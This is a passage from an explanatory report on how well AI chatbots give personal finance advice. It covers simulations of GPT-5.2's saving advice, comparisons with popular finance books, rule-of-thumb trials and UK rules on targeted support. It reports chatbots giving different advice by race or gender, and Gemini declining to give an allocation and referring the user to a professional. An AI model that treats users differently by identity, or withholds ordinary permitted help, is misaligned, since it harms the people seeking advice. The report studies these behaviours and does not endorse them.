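| 10% | $54,000 | $26,000 | 6% | 24% |
| One third | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Half | $30,000 | $50,000 | 3% | 14% |

Saving 10%, a common rule of thumb, removes roughly half of the loss from saving nothing. Saving too much also does harm, which a rubric that simply rewards encouragement to save would miss. (In a March draft of the study, Choukhmane and colleagues cited work from 2025 by Hao and Xie, who found that earlier AI models could be far from the right answer to a two-period problem even with the formula in the prompt.)

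The full model covers 68 years. People may lose their jobs before they retire at 65, and they live to 89 at most. They pay tax, receive Social Security and can't borrow. Safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation, and stocks earn 6.4 percentage points more on average, but their returns vary widely. The best choice at any age depends on savings, pay, job status and what might happen next, so a computer has to calculate it.

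### What following the advice would improve

A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Among simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30 and nearly all owned stocks. The simulated people held an average of about 65% of their wealth in stocks, compared with about 30% for the respondents, and they reduced that share after age 45, as they should according to the theory.

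Most of the stock holdings were in diversified funds. By retirement, about 35% of the simulated people held some individual stocks and about half held other risky assets such as gold or cryptocurrency, but each typically made up only 2% to 3% of the holder's wealth.

GPT-5.2's answers also covered points that people had left out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having easily accessible cash, but 84% of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. The advice also changed sensibly with what people mentioned. It recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of their income and holding slightly less in stocks when they mentioned inflation or a possible recession, and saving about 10 points less when they mentioned financial hardship.

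Tim de Silva told Stanford's business school that this is better than how many people decide, such as by asking friends and family (Blumberg, 2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*). It is also more than one might expect from models not trained for the purpose. De Silva attributes the models' bias towards saving to their training text, much of which is about people not saving enough.

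But the improvement takes decades. The researchers also calculated a one-shot benchmark, in which each respondent follows the answer to their own messages for one year. Stock ownership rises by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share of wealth in stocks rises by about 5 percentage points. Fewer people have less than $10,000, but many still do, because one year's saving can't make up for years without any. A 55-year-old who starts asking ChatGPT today is much closer to this benchmark than to a simulated 55-year-old who has followed its advice since age 22.

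### Where the advice departs from the best plan

The table compares simulated people who have jobs with people who face the same luck but follow the life cycle model. Amounts are averages in 2025 dollars.

| Age | Spending, advice | Spending, best plan | Wealth, advice | Wealth, best plan | In stocks, advice | In stocks, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | $34,637 | $25,450 | $46,964 | $70,262 | 45% | 86% |
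| 30–39 | $47,804 | $43,469 | $215,949 | $334,886 | 69% | 97% |
| 40–49 | $53,918 | $64,936 | $618,130 | $736,493 | 73% | 82% |
| 50–59 | $54,914 | $85,830 | $1,350,137 | $1,124,386 | 66% | 67% |
| 60–64 | $53,437 | $99,249 | $2,147,938 | $1,315,676 | 59% | 57% |

People who follow the chatbot save too little when young and far too much later. In their early sixties, they have about $830,000 more than under the best plan but spend just over half as much. This lowers their well-being, because money they never spend does them no good in this model. Choukhmane and colleagues don't calculate the size of the loss, and the two-period example shows why any such figure would depend heavily on γ.

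The life cycle model can also be used to infer what kind of person would choose to save as the chatbot advises. It fits the advice best with a β of 1.034, so this person would value next year's well-being 3.4% more than this year's. Compounded over 40 years, a 25-year-old would value well-being at 65 about 3.8 times as much as well-being today. Economists normally expect β to be below 1. The best plan in the table probably uses the same fitted value, since it has people in their twenties living on $25,450 out of average take-home pay of $44,145. For a person with ordinary patience, the chatbot's savings target would be even further above the best one.

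Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may set high targets because people tend to fall short of them, and the two-period example supports this. A person who needs to save $20,000 a year but always saves only two thirds of what they intend to would do best with a target of $30,000. The advice is too cautious only for people who follow it exactly, as everyone in the simulation does.

Multiples of 10% make up 31% of the recommended saving rates, and multiples of $5,000 make up 34% of the yearly saving amounts. Rounding by itself does little harm. For someone who takes home $60,000 a year, the difference between saving 20% and 21% is $600.

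The rule for withdrawals matters more. Over 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement are at or below 4% of savings, but withdrawals that small are almost never optimal in the life cycle model because they can leave too much unspent. For example, someone who retires at 65 with $1 million in safe savings earning 2%, and who will certainly not live past 89, can spend about $51,000 a year from them. Spending $40,000 a year would leave about $360,000 at the end.

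These withdrawals also differ from Bengen's 4% rule, because GPT-5 Mini applies the percentage to every year's balance and not just the first. If $1 million falls to $768,000 after a withdrawal and a market loss, Bengen's retiree still takes $40,000 (plus inflation), but the simulated one takes $30,720. Part of the uneven spending in retirement may therefore come from how the researchers converted the advice into yearly withdrawals. That conversion can't be the main reason the withdrawals were low, because 92% of them were still at or below 4% when GPT-5.2 gave the figures directly.

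Real retirees also have better reasons for caution than simulated ones. They may live past 90 and may need long-term care, a risk the life cycle model leaves out.

When simulated people lose their jobs, their income falls by about half, and those following the advice cut their spending by about as much. Under the best plan, they would draw on their savings, and their spending would barely fall. Unemployed people in their fifties who follow the advice have $1.23 million on average but spend only $24,952 a year, about $3,200 more than their benefits. Those in their twenties save 17% of their benefits when they should be drawing on their savings.

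This is the most serious failure, since an emergency fund is of little use if a person never spends it. Many respondents hadn't mentioned any savings, but that explains little of the problem with GPT-5.2, because the cuts were nearly as deep when the researchers added every balance to the prompt. The researchers also matched people on age, income and employment but not on wealth, which may partly explain the cuts, because a simulated millionaire who loses a job may ask for help in the words of someone who really was short of money.

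Suppose a person has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 25%. Stocks now make up 65% of the portfolio, and rebalancing to the original 60% would mean selling $6,000 of them. The life cycle model rebalances every year, but GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left existing savings alone, so the mix moved almost one-for-one with the market. Real households do better, offsetting about half of such changes in a study of household portfolios that Choukhmane and colleagues cite.

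### What a better question changes

To find out how much of this was due to the questions, the researchers wrote their own, which they call the academic prompt. In it, they tell GPT-5.2 to act as a financial adviser trained in portfolio theory and life cycle planning who works in the client's best interest. The prompt lists the client's age, job, pay, past earnings and balances, along with assumptions that include the return on safe savings, unchanged tax law and a normal life expectancy. The client is single and says "I do not care about wealth after death".

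With this prompt, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and the 4% limit. Spending no longer rose and fell with income over a lifetime, and retirees used up more of their savings. The drop in spending after a job loss was smaller and ended sooner. The fitted β fell from 1.034 to 0.990, which implies close to ordinary patience. Rebalancing did not improve.

The study gives only weak support for the idea that people should give a chatbot more facts about their finances. When the researchers added all the balances to people's own messages and asked for figures, the share of saving rates at multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 19%, while spending after a job loss hardly changed. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the rest of the academic prompt, which includes assumptions, a mention of life cycle planning and a statement about death. The statement about death alone could explain much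 of the faster spending in retirement, because it rules out a wish to leave money to children, which few respondents mentioned but some surely have.

So part of what looks like a bad answer under the ordinary prompts comes from the chatbot guessing what the user wants. A chatbot could ask "Do you want to leave money to anyone?" and get the same information that sentence in the academic prompt gave it. The simulation didn't allow this, because each person sent one message and got one reply.

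Few people will write the academic prompt themselves. One typical respondent asked, "Where should I invest starting with $50 & consistently adding $25 a month after?" As Taha Choukhmane says in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is." According to WNYC, finance experts think AI works best for very basic questions and for people who supply a lot of detail, which leaves out many people in between. A company could also improve answers for everyone by putting the academic prompt in its chatbot's standing instructions, although it would have to remove the assumption about death.

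### Who ends up with less

The researchers then repeated the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time. Everyone had the same luck with jobs and markets, so any difference in wealth came from what the group wrote and how GPT-5.2 replied.

| Messages written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got none wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) less | 1.6 points less in stocks |
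| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) less | 4.3% less saved over the years |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) less | 2.9 points less in stocks |

A grader who read the answers one at a time would probably not notice any of this. An answer that recommends 62% in stocks and one that recommends 65% are both reasonable, and GPT-5.2 can easily give both to the same person. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points. Random variation largely cancels out over a lifetime of questions, but a small difference that is always in the same direction adds up.

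The researchers separated the effect of what people wrote from the effect of knowing their gender. They took the 83% of message sets that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. When a woman had written the messages, GPT-5.2 recommended a share in diversified stocks that was 0.96 percentage points lower in a given year, regardless of the label. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to the same messages lowered the share by another 0.54 points. About two thirds of the gap came from what people wrote, and one third from GPT-5.2 treating identical text differently. Vereckey applies this split to the gap in wealth at 60, but the experiment measured only the yearly stock recommendation. In the same test with race, the labels made almost no difference.

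Lower wealth isn't always a worse result. A person who dislikes risk may be happier with fewer stocks, and women in the survey wrote more about debt and safe accounts. The difference due to the label is harder to defend, because users were never told that their gender had affected GPT-5.2's advice. By the standard of the life cycle model, most people would save too much if they followed GPT-5.2's advice, so those who had not used AI before, and who were told to save less, may have received better advice.

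### What the simulation leaves out

Choukhmane and colleagues say that they measured the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. Newer studies suggest that people do act on some of the advice they receive. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used trading records from an American wealth management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted the assistant moved 7.6 percentage points towards index funds and away from individual stocks. This reduced the return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points a year, or $430 on a $100,000 portfolio. These investors already used an investment app, so other people may respond less.

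In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran a randomised trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and the conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their plans and their actual spending. Neither study shows that anyone would follow a chatbot's advice for 68 years. People who follow the advice to save but ignore the advice on stocks, for instance, will end up with much less than the simulated people.

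The choice of theory is a bigger problem for the detailed comparisons than for the broad ones. In nearly every life cycle model, the best plan includes a savings buffer, diversified stocks and less risk in old age, and the researchers limit their praise to these principles. But an adviser would need a good explanation for telling a 35-year-old to put 97% of their savings in stocks, or a 25-year-old to live on 58% of their take-home pay, as the exact best plan does. By the standards of ordinary financial advice, GPT-5.2's lower figures for young people might well be the better answer.

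The dollar amounts also depend on stocks doing as well as they did between 1925 and 2006. Someone who invests $10,000 a year for 40 years, with 65% in stocks, would have about $1.6 million before tax at the study's average returns. The same person would have about $970,000 if stocks beat safe savings by only half as much. The gaps for women and for people with lower financial literacy would shrink too, because those gaps come mostly from holding fewer stocks.

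The simulation leaves out debt, although "debt" was one of the most common words in people's messages. Simulated people can't borrow, and GPT-5 Mini counts debt payments as spending. Putting $5,000 towards a credit card at 22% would save someone $1,100 a year in interest. If GPT-5.2 recommends this, the simulation records $5,000 of consumption and no benefit, so good advice on debt looks like a failure to save.

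The wording of the survey may also have improved the results. Respondents had to ask how to invest "between stocks and safer options", which invites an answer about the overall mix. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several AI models to recommend stocks and got undiversified portfolios of companies chosen mainly for their media attention. Choukhmane and colleagues accept that open-ended questions would be more realistic, but say the answers would be harder to compare and simulate.

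The results hold for other models. The fitted β was 1.054 with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Both models relied on the same simple rules, cut spending sharply after a job loss and let portfolios drift. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-5.2, but all three models went through the same survey, translation rules and simulated economy, so comparing them can't rule out a fault in those.

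For this report's question, the simulation's most important omission is the rules for particular accounts. Simulated people keep everything in taxable savings, and GPT-5 Mini records only what the person buys, not the type of account. The simulation therefore left out the advice to the 26-year-old to use a 401(k) (a workplace pension account) and a Roth IRA before anything else. If GPT-5.2 had instead told the person to pay twice the legal limit into an IRA, the result would have been the same, with no penalty. The simulation would also have missed the pension mistake in Saturn's test that could have cost £17,500.

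The simulation does not penalize an answer for leaving out employer contributions to a 401(k), which can be worth more than the differences the study measures. Many American employers add to what a worker contributes. If a worker earning $60,000 contributes 6% of salary and the employer adds half that amount, the worker gets an extra $1,800 a year. Over 40 years at the study's average returns, that grows to about $290,000 before tax, nearly three times the largest gap between groups in the table.

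The researchers say that these limits are a choice others can change, and that the method could cover insurance, housing and credit. To catch a missing tax rule, someone would have to add the account to the simulated economy, with its limit, deadline and penalty, and have the translator record which account the chatbot named. Each rule would need the same work, so the researchers would first have to decide which rules matter enough to include, much as someone writing a rubric does.

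## Simple rules compared with tailored plans in household finance

The simulated people in Choukhmane and colleagues' study did exactly what the chatbot recommended, every year for 68 years. Real people forget, put things off and give up, so a rough rule they follow can leave them better off than a better plan they abandon. Economists began studying this before people asked chatbots about money, by looking at popular finance books and training courses for small businesses.

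James Choi's *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (2022) compares economists' recommendations with the advice in 47 of the 50 most popular personal finance books on Goodreads, leaving out three that did not cover the relevant topics. Choi found frequent disagreement and did not assume that the economists were always right.

### A steady share of income, or less when young

In 21 of the books, the author recommends saving the same share of income at every age, usually 10% to 15%. Economists who use life cycle models aim for steady spending instead and let saving vary. Pay tends to rise until midlife, so in the standard version young workers save little or borrow, middle-aged workers save a lot, and retirees spend what they have saved.

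Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year from age 25 to 34 and $70,000 from 35 to 64, then receives $24,000 a year in Social Security for 20 years. If we ignore tax, interest and inflation, and assume the worker can't borrow, the plan that keeps spending steadiest is to save nothing for the first ten years and then 26% of pay until retirement. The table compares yearly spending under that plan, under a constant saving rate of 15%, and under a plan that goes wrong at 35.

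| Saving plan | Spending at 25–34 | Spending at 35–64 | Spending at 65–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of pay throughout | $34,000 | $59,500 | $42,750 |
| Nothing until 35, then 26% | $40,000 | $51,600 | $51,600 |
| Nothing until 35, then only 5% | $40,000 | $66,500 | $29,250 |

Waiting works well if the person does start saving a quarter of their pay at 35. If they save only 5%, their spending falls by more than half when they retire. David Chilton, one of the popular authors, rejects the economists' plan for this reason, writing that "it seldom works in the living room" because people can't become big savers overnight. Choi notes that economic models almost always leave out the value of saving as a habit, and calls this a potentially important oversight.

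The books' other main argument, compound interest, is weaker. Thirty-one of them give it as a reason to start saving at once. Economists also count the interest a young saver would earn, but they weigh it against how much more the money is worth to the saver now, while their salary is low. The best amount to save this year can therefore still be zero.

Economists don't all give the same answer either. The best plan in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation has people in their twenties living on 58% of their take-home pay, whereas other models of the same kind recommend saving little when young. Much of the difference probably comes from the unusual patience that the researchers inferred from the chatbot's advice. A grader who wanted to mark "save 15%" against economic theory would first have to decide how patient the user is.

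Like the bare 25-times rule, most of the books also leave out Social Security. Only four of the 45 that advise on saving tell readers to take it into account, even though it replaced 64% of final earnings for the typical new claimant in their mid-sixties in 2005. The omission is just as harmful in a best-selling book as in a chatbot's answer, but it means the chatbot's answer may be no worse than the book it replaces.

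### The smallest debt or the costliest

Economists normally recommend paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first. Ten of the books agree and ten recommend something else, usually a version of the "debt snowball" popularized by the radio host Dave Ramsey. Under this method, the borrower makes the minimum payment on every debt and puts all spare money towards the smallest one. Once that debt is paid off, its payment goes towards the next smallest.

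Suppose someone owes $2,000 on a loan at 12% a year and $6,000 on a credit card at 24%, with interest added monthly. They can pay $500 a month, and the minimum payments are $50 on the loan and $150 on the card. If they start with the card, they pay $450 towards it and $50 towards the loan. If they start with the loan, they pay $350 towards it and $150 towards the card.

| | Costliest first | Smallest first |
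|---|---|---|
| First debt gone | Month 16 | Month 6 |
| Both debts gone | Month 19 | Month 20 |
| Total interest | $1,357 | $1,640 |

Paying the smaller debt first, known as the snowball method, costs about $280 more and takes a month longer, but the borrower clears one debt ten months sooner. Ramsey concedes that the economists may be right about the mathematics but defends the snowball as a way to change behaviour: "You need some quick wins or you will lose steam".

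A borrower who starts with the card, gets discouraged after eight months and pays only the minimums from then on will be in debt for 52 months and pay about $2,320 in interest, which is $680 more than if they had finished the snowball. On these figures, Ramsey's advice to start with the smaller debt is cheaper on average only if it keeps about three in ten borrowers from giving up in this way. That is a large effect to expect from one early success, though it may be realistic for people who have already abandoned several plans. Choi reports Ramsey's argument but does not test it.

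The economists' rule has exceptions too. Choi notes that someone who may default on some debts might do better to prioritize a loan secured on their house or car, even if its rate is lower. This resembles Saturn's objection to chatbots that put expensive debts ahead of rent arrears. So if a chatbot tells a user to pay the smallest debt first, one expert could mark the answer wrong, another could mark it right, and a third could refuse to accept either rule without knowing whether the user is about to lose their home.

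### Why an easier rule can work better

Choi suggests that popular advice may be more useful to ordinary people than economists' advice because people can usually work out what it recommends without a computer, and because it allows for limited willpower. Mortgage refinancing illustrates the first reason. Economists have derived an approximately optimal rule for when to refinance, but to use it a borrower needs to know how much mortgage rates vary, the cost of refinancing, their tax rate, how heavily to discount future payments, the remaining debt and when they expect to move. One of the popular books recommends refinancing if rates fall by at least one percentage point. A borrower who uses that rule will sometimes refinance too early or too late, but one who can't work out the optimal rule may never refinance at all.

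People seem to act on simple advice. Ramsey's radio show urges listeners to save more, and Choi cites research by Felix Chopra, who found that exposure to the show reduced households' retail spending by at least 5.4%.

That is also why a bad rule can do a lot of damage. Ramsey recommends in two of his books that retirees spend 8% of their savings a year, assuming that investments earn 12% and inflation is 4%. If investments earn only 4% more than inflation, a retiree who starts at 8% and raises withdrawals with prices will run out of money in about 17 years. Seven other books recommend 4%, which is just as easy to remember.

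### Teaching a rule or teaching accounting

Choi's comparison can't show whether people do better with a simple rule, because the books' readers chose what to read. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014), in *Keeping It Simple*, came closer with a randomised experiment on 1,193 clients of ADOPEM, a bank in the Dominican Republic that makes small loans to people on low incomes. Nine in ten of these clients were women, and most ran tiny businesses such as shops and beauty salons, with typical sales of about $85 a week.

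The researchers offered 402 clients a standard accounting course and 404 a course in rules of thumb, while the other 387 received no training. Both courses met once a week for three hours, the accounting course for six weeks and the rule-of-thumb course for five. The accounting students learned to keep daily records, add them up each month and calculate whether the business had made a profit. The rule-of-thumb students learned to keep business and household money in two drawers, and to leave an IOU whenever they moved cash between them. At the end of the month, they counted what was in the business drawer.

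The table shows results from a survey at least a year after the courses ended.

| Outcome | No training | Effect of accounting course | Effect of rule-of-thumb course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept business and household cash separate | 71% | none | +8 points |
| Kept accounting records | 58% | +4 points | +11 points |
| Had any savings | 53% | +2 points | +8 points |
| Gave inconsistent sales or profit figures | 50% | –4 points | –9 points |
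| Sales in a bad week, in pesos | 5,232 | –660 | +979 |

None of the accounting course's effects in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. The rule-of-thumb course's effects are distinguishable from zero, although the evidence is weaker for savings and sales. The fall in inconsistent figures is especially useful evidence, because people taught to keep two drawers can easily claim that they do, but consistent accounts are harder to fake.

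The experiment provides weaker evidence about which course is better. The difference between the courses on the researchers' overall index of business practices could be due to chance, though it was much clearer among the quarter of clients who had managed their businesses worst at the start. The sales result loses statistical significance when the researchers don't adjust for differences in sales before the training. Clients may also have taken some of the extra sales from neighbouring competitors.

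More explanation did not rescue the accounting course. Trainers visited half of the clients in both groups at their businesses to go over the material again, and Drexler and colleagues found no significant improvement from this. ideas42's *The Power of Heuristics* (2014) offers an explanation from research on memory, which is that people are more likely to recall and act on one easy rule than on a complex account of the theory behind it. (ideas42 is not a neutral observer. It helped to pay for the Dominican experiment, and Schoar was affiliated with it.)

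### What later trials found

*Less is More* (Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero, 2019) reports a similar experiment with small business owners in Ecuador. A single four-hour session on rules of thumb raised sales by 7.3% and profits by 8.2%, while traditional training had no significant effect on either. The benefits were larger for people who did worse on a test of memory for strings of digits, as one would expect if the rules helped because they were simple. But the rule-of-thumb course had other advantages. Its designers had tailored it to local businesses, and bank officers checked for 30 days whether participants who accepted a "challenge" were following the rules, so a plain list of the same rules might have achieved less.

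Delivering the rules by phone has worked less well. Cole, Joshi and Schoar (2024), in *Heuristics on Call*, tested this in India and the Philippines and found a small improvement in business practices, but no evidence of higher sales or profits. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain or a loss. In an Indian phone trial described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Rules of Thumb*, few people listened to most of the messages. Those who did reported better practices and sales, but they may already have been more motivated than the other business owners.

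These trials are only indirect evidence about household advice, although a shopkeeper's business and household money are often the same money, and the Dominican rule-of-thumb course seems to have led more people to save. A shopkeeper who uses the two drawers every day soon notices if they don't help, but someone who asks how much they need to retire may act on the answer once and discover a mistake 20 years later. The results therefore support short answers about budgeting, regular saving and debt more than short answers about pension tax. The courses also had teachers and homework, so the phone messages are a closer match for a chatbot's reply.

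### Seven chatbots and three households

In a June 2026 article in the *Journal of Financial Planning*, Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini tested how much chatbots disagree with one another. According to Quartz (2026), they put three questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in August 2025, then changed only the race or gender of the person in the question.

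The family in the savings question had two children, one earner on $100,000 a year and no mortgage. The chatbots recommended emergency savings of $19,500 to $37,500. The usual rule of thumb, to keep three to six months' expenses, can justify that whole range. If the family spends $6,250 a month, three months' expenses are $18,750 and six months' are $37,500.

The choice still matters to the family. With $19,500, they could cover about three months without a salary, and a longer job search would push them into debt. With $37,500, they would hold $18,000 more in cash and give up $900 a year if that money could have earned five percentage points more elsewhere. A short answer can address this by adding a clause such as "nearer six months if you rely on one income", which would help this family more than a page on types of savings account.

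The chatbots' answers varied least on the retirement question, although published accounts of those answers conflict. In the university's own summary, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, Peat (2026) reports that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year. White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, reports that two recommended 5%, and Quartz reports that two did so for only some of the people described. Both rates are within the range that Bengen and Morningstar have published, but 5% is safer for retirees who are willing to cut back after bad years than for those who are not.

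For the investment question, the researchers described a 30-year-old with $300,000 and a low tolerance for risk. Six chatbots recommended putting between 15% and 40% in stocks, while Gemini declined to give an allocation and suggested consulting a professional. White points out that a popular rule, 100 minus your age, would give 70%. That rule ignores risk tolerance. If stocks fell by 30%, this investor would lose $36,000 with 40% in stocks and $63,000 with 70%, and someone who dislikes risk might well sell at the bottom. A grader who relied on the rule would mark all six answers wrong because they took the investor's risk tolerance into account.

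To separate variation from error, a grader can ask whether any fact about the household would make the answer right. A secure job could justify $19,500, and flexible spending could justify 5%. But DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds when the investor was an African American man and 30% when the investor was a white man or woman, with the same income, savings and attitude to risk. A grader who saw either allocation alone might accept it, but nothing in the question justifies the difference, which amounts to $135,000 of this person's portfolio. Peat also reports that three of the chatbots recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. The researchers considered the advice sound overall, but someone who sees only their own answer could easily miss the bias.

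Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, so a fair test of bias needs many repetitions. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose between three portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, five times each. Each model made the same choice all five times for 83% to 92% of clients. Ethnicity had no detectable effect on GPT's or Claude's choices, but Gemini chose slightly more cautious portfolios for non-white clients. The prompts set out every client's finances in full, which ordinary users rarely do, and ethnicity may matter more when a chatbot has less information.

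All three models agreed on only 72.9% of the clients. Most of the disagreement was about how cautious to be. Claude chose a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 clients and a safer one for three. Claude also took more risk with money for a child's education than with retirement savings, while the other two models took less. Most advisers would probably agree with the other two, because it is easier to retire a year late than to start university a year late. For the other clients the models disagreed on, a rubric with a single right portfolio would mainly measure whether a model's choices matched the rubric author's risk tolerance.

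### What people would get from an adviser

Human advisers disagree too, and their own interests can affect what they recommend. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* cites an audit study in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers steered clients away from cheap index funds, which follow the market, and towards actively managed funds with higher fees. It also cites research by Juhani Linnainmaa and colleagues, who found that advisers recommended portfolios that matched their own beliefs more than their clients' tolerance for risk. A conversation with an adviser can therefore feel tailored even when the advice doesn't fit the client's needs.

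Steering clients into actively managed funds is expensive. Choi cites an estimate that the average actively managed American stock fund earns 0.67 percentage points a year less than the average fund that follows the market. Over 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $574,000 at 6% a year, but to about $475,000 at 5.33%. Of the popular books, 24 recommend index funds and only seven recommend active ones, so a reader who follows their usual advice could end up almost $100,000 ahead of a client whose adviser recommends an active fund.

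Good advice also costs money. The retiree who needs $36,000 a year on top of Social Security would have to save about $923,000 at Morningstar's rate. An adviser's fee of 1% of savings a year, which is common in the United States, would lower that rate to 3.4% and raise the target to $1,059,000. The adviser would easily be worth the extra $136,000 to someone who had forgotten to subtract Social Security and was trying to save $600,000 too much. But the adviser could correct that mistake in one conversation and would charge the fee for 30 years.

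## How the UK regulator treats help that falls short of full advice

Only 9% of UK adults received regulated advice about investments, pension saving or retirement planning in the year to May 2024, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025). The FCA estimates that 23 million people get too little help from the advice and guidance on offer. In response, it introduced targeted support, a new kind of help that authorised firms could start giving on 6 April 2026. It thinks this could reach at least 18 million people within a decade. Firms can now offer three levels of help with a pension or an investment, each with its own legal test.

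### Guidance, advice and the level between them

Guidance covers facts, explanations and general options, and leaves the decision to the customer. MoneyHelper, a government-backed service, offers it for free. Guidance can take account of a person's circumstances, but it normally becomes regulated advice if it includes a recommendation to buy, sell or keep a particular investment. For example, suggesting that someone consider an annuity (a product that turns savings into a guaranteed income) is guidance, but recommending a particular insurer's annuity is advice.

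The line is often less clear than that, because context can turn information into advice. If a bank asks a customer about their goals and then shows them details of a single fund, the customer may well take that as a recommendation. The FCA says this makes firms wary of giving any specific help.

Regulated advice must suit the individual client. It is expensive because the adviser has to find out about the client's finances, objectives, knowledge and experience before recommending anything.

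To provide targeted support, a firm defines a consumer segment, a group of people with a shared need and usually some shared characteristics. It then prepares one "ready-made suggestion" for that group. The main test, in the FCA rulebook's *COBS 9B.4 Design of targeted support service* (2026), is that the firm must have reasonable grounds to believe the suggestion is suitable for an individual in the segment. Unlike an adviser, the firm doesn't have to assess each customer's full circumstances.

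The same rules set a minimum and a maximum for how much detail the firm uses, whereas Saturn's marking had no maximum. The firm must define the segment closely enough to judge whether the suggestion is suitable, but not so closely that an advice firm would consider it a comprehensive look at someone's circumstances. A customer who had answered 40 questions would reasonably think they had received full advice.

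Firms can also make assumptions about a segment, but not about anything that matters to the suggestion. The FCA's *Targeted support* (2026) says a firm has to check a fact if wrongly assuming it would create "a more than negligible risk" of an unsuitable suggestion. *Navigating targeted support* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, says a firm that suggests investing spare cash can't assume that the customer has an emergency fund, but can assume that the customer wants to beat inflation. This is close to the idea of a material omission, but stricter, since a small risk of harm is enough to require a check.

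### A pension that is running out

A 68-year-old woman has £150,000 in a pension. She withdraws £15,000 a year and raises that amount with inflation. If her investments earn 2% a year more than inflation, the money will run out in about 11 years, when she is 79. If she withdrew £7,500 a year instead, it would last until she is about 93.

Half of what she withdraws goes towards a mortgage that she will pay off in two years. The table shows what she might hear at each level. The segment and its 5% suggestion are invented, but the FCA uses unsustainable withdrawals as one of its examples.

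| | Guidance | Targeted support | Regulated advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider knows | Perhaps only her question | She is 65 to 69, has £100,000 to £200,000 in pensions, withdraws over 8% a year, and has no serious illness or guaranteed pension from an employer | Her full finances, health, family and plans |
| What she hears | Withdrawing 10% a year can empty a pension in about 11 years, and smaller withdrawals last longer | Cut withdrawals from this pension to 5% of its value, or £7,500 a year | Keep taking £15,000 until the mortgage ends, then take £7,500 |
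| Legal test | Clear, fair and not misleading, if it comes from an authorised firm | Suitable for an individual in the segment | Suitable for her |
| When the money runs out | Depends on what she decides | Age 93 | Age 90 |

The advice is the best of the three for her, even though the money runs out three years earlier than under targeted support. If she cut her withdrawals immediately, she could fall behind on the mortgage.

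Freshfields reports that the FCA considers mortgage repayments and expected inheritances too detailed for this kind of segment, because using them would require analysing each person's cash flow. Age bands, total pension savings and average life expectancy are acceptable.

If she mentions the mortgage, though, the FCA's *COBS 9B.5 Delivery of targeted support* (2026) requires the firm to consider whether to ask more, try a different segment or end the process. The firm must use accurate and current information to check that she fits the segment, and must withhold the suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something that indicates the suggestion may not suit her. If she doesn't mention the mortgage, and the only record is in an application from several years ago, the firm may have no duty to find that record, so it could follow every rule and still give her a suggestion that puts her home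 at risk.

Disclosure reduces that risk. The FCA's *COBS 9B.6 Disclosure* (2026) requires the firm to call the service "Targeted Support", to explain that it hasn't fully considered her circumstances, and to list the group's characteristics. The firm must also tell her if it considered only a limited range of products, such as its own. The list would show her that the firm hadn't taken a mortgage into account, but this helps only if she reads it and realises why the omission matters. Firms have to test whether customers understand these disclosures, and the FCA doesn't want long disclaimers.

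A firm can't use targeted support to recommend a specific annuity or tell someone to combine their pensions, whatever segment that person is in. The FCA excludes both because the decisions depend too much on the individual, and a lifetime annuity is also irreversible.

American law makes a similar distinction between education and a recommendation. Under 1996 guidance from the Department of Labor, an employer can give workers general information about investing, including sample mixes of stocks and bonds for people of different ages, without taking on an adviser's legal duties. Since 2020, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. A message is more likely to count as a recommendation if the customer could reasonably see it as a call to action, or if it is tailored to them. "People in their thirties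 often hold mostly stocks" would normally be education, while "move your $40,000 into this fund" would be a recommendation.

### Where a general-purpose chatbot stands

The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Gareth Fatchett, who writes for the trade press from a law firm, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He acknowledges "genuine legal complications" but thinks the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny. His doubt is understandable, because a chatbot can name a fund for someone who has just described their savings and goals, and that would look very much like a personal recommendation if a human adviser did it.

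The dispute matters less for top-line answers such as "about 25 times your yearly spending". That answer doesn't recommend a particular investment, so it would be guidance even if a bank gave it. The legal question becomes serious when the user then asks, "So what should I buy?"

A customer who gets a wrong answer from an authorised firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. According to the law firm CMS's *The Mills Review*, few people who trust chatbots with money questions know that they would have no such formal route.

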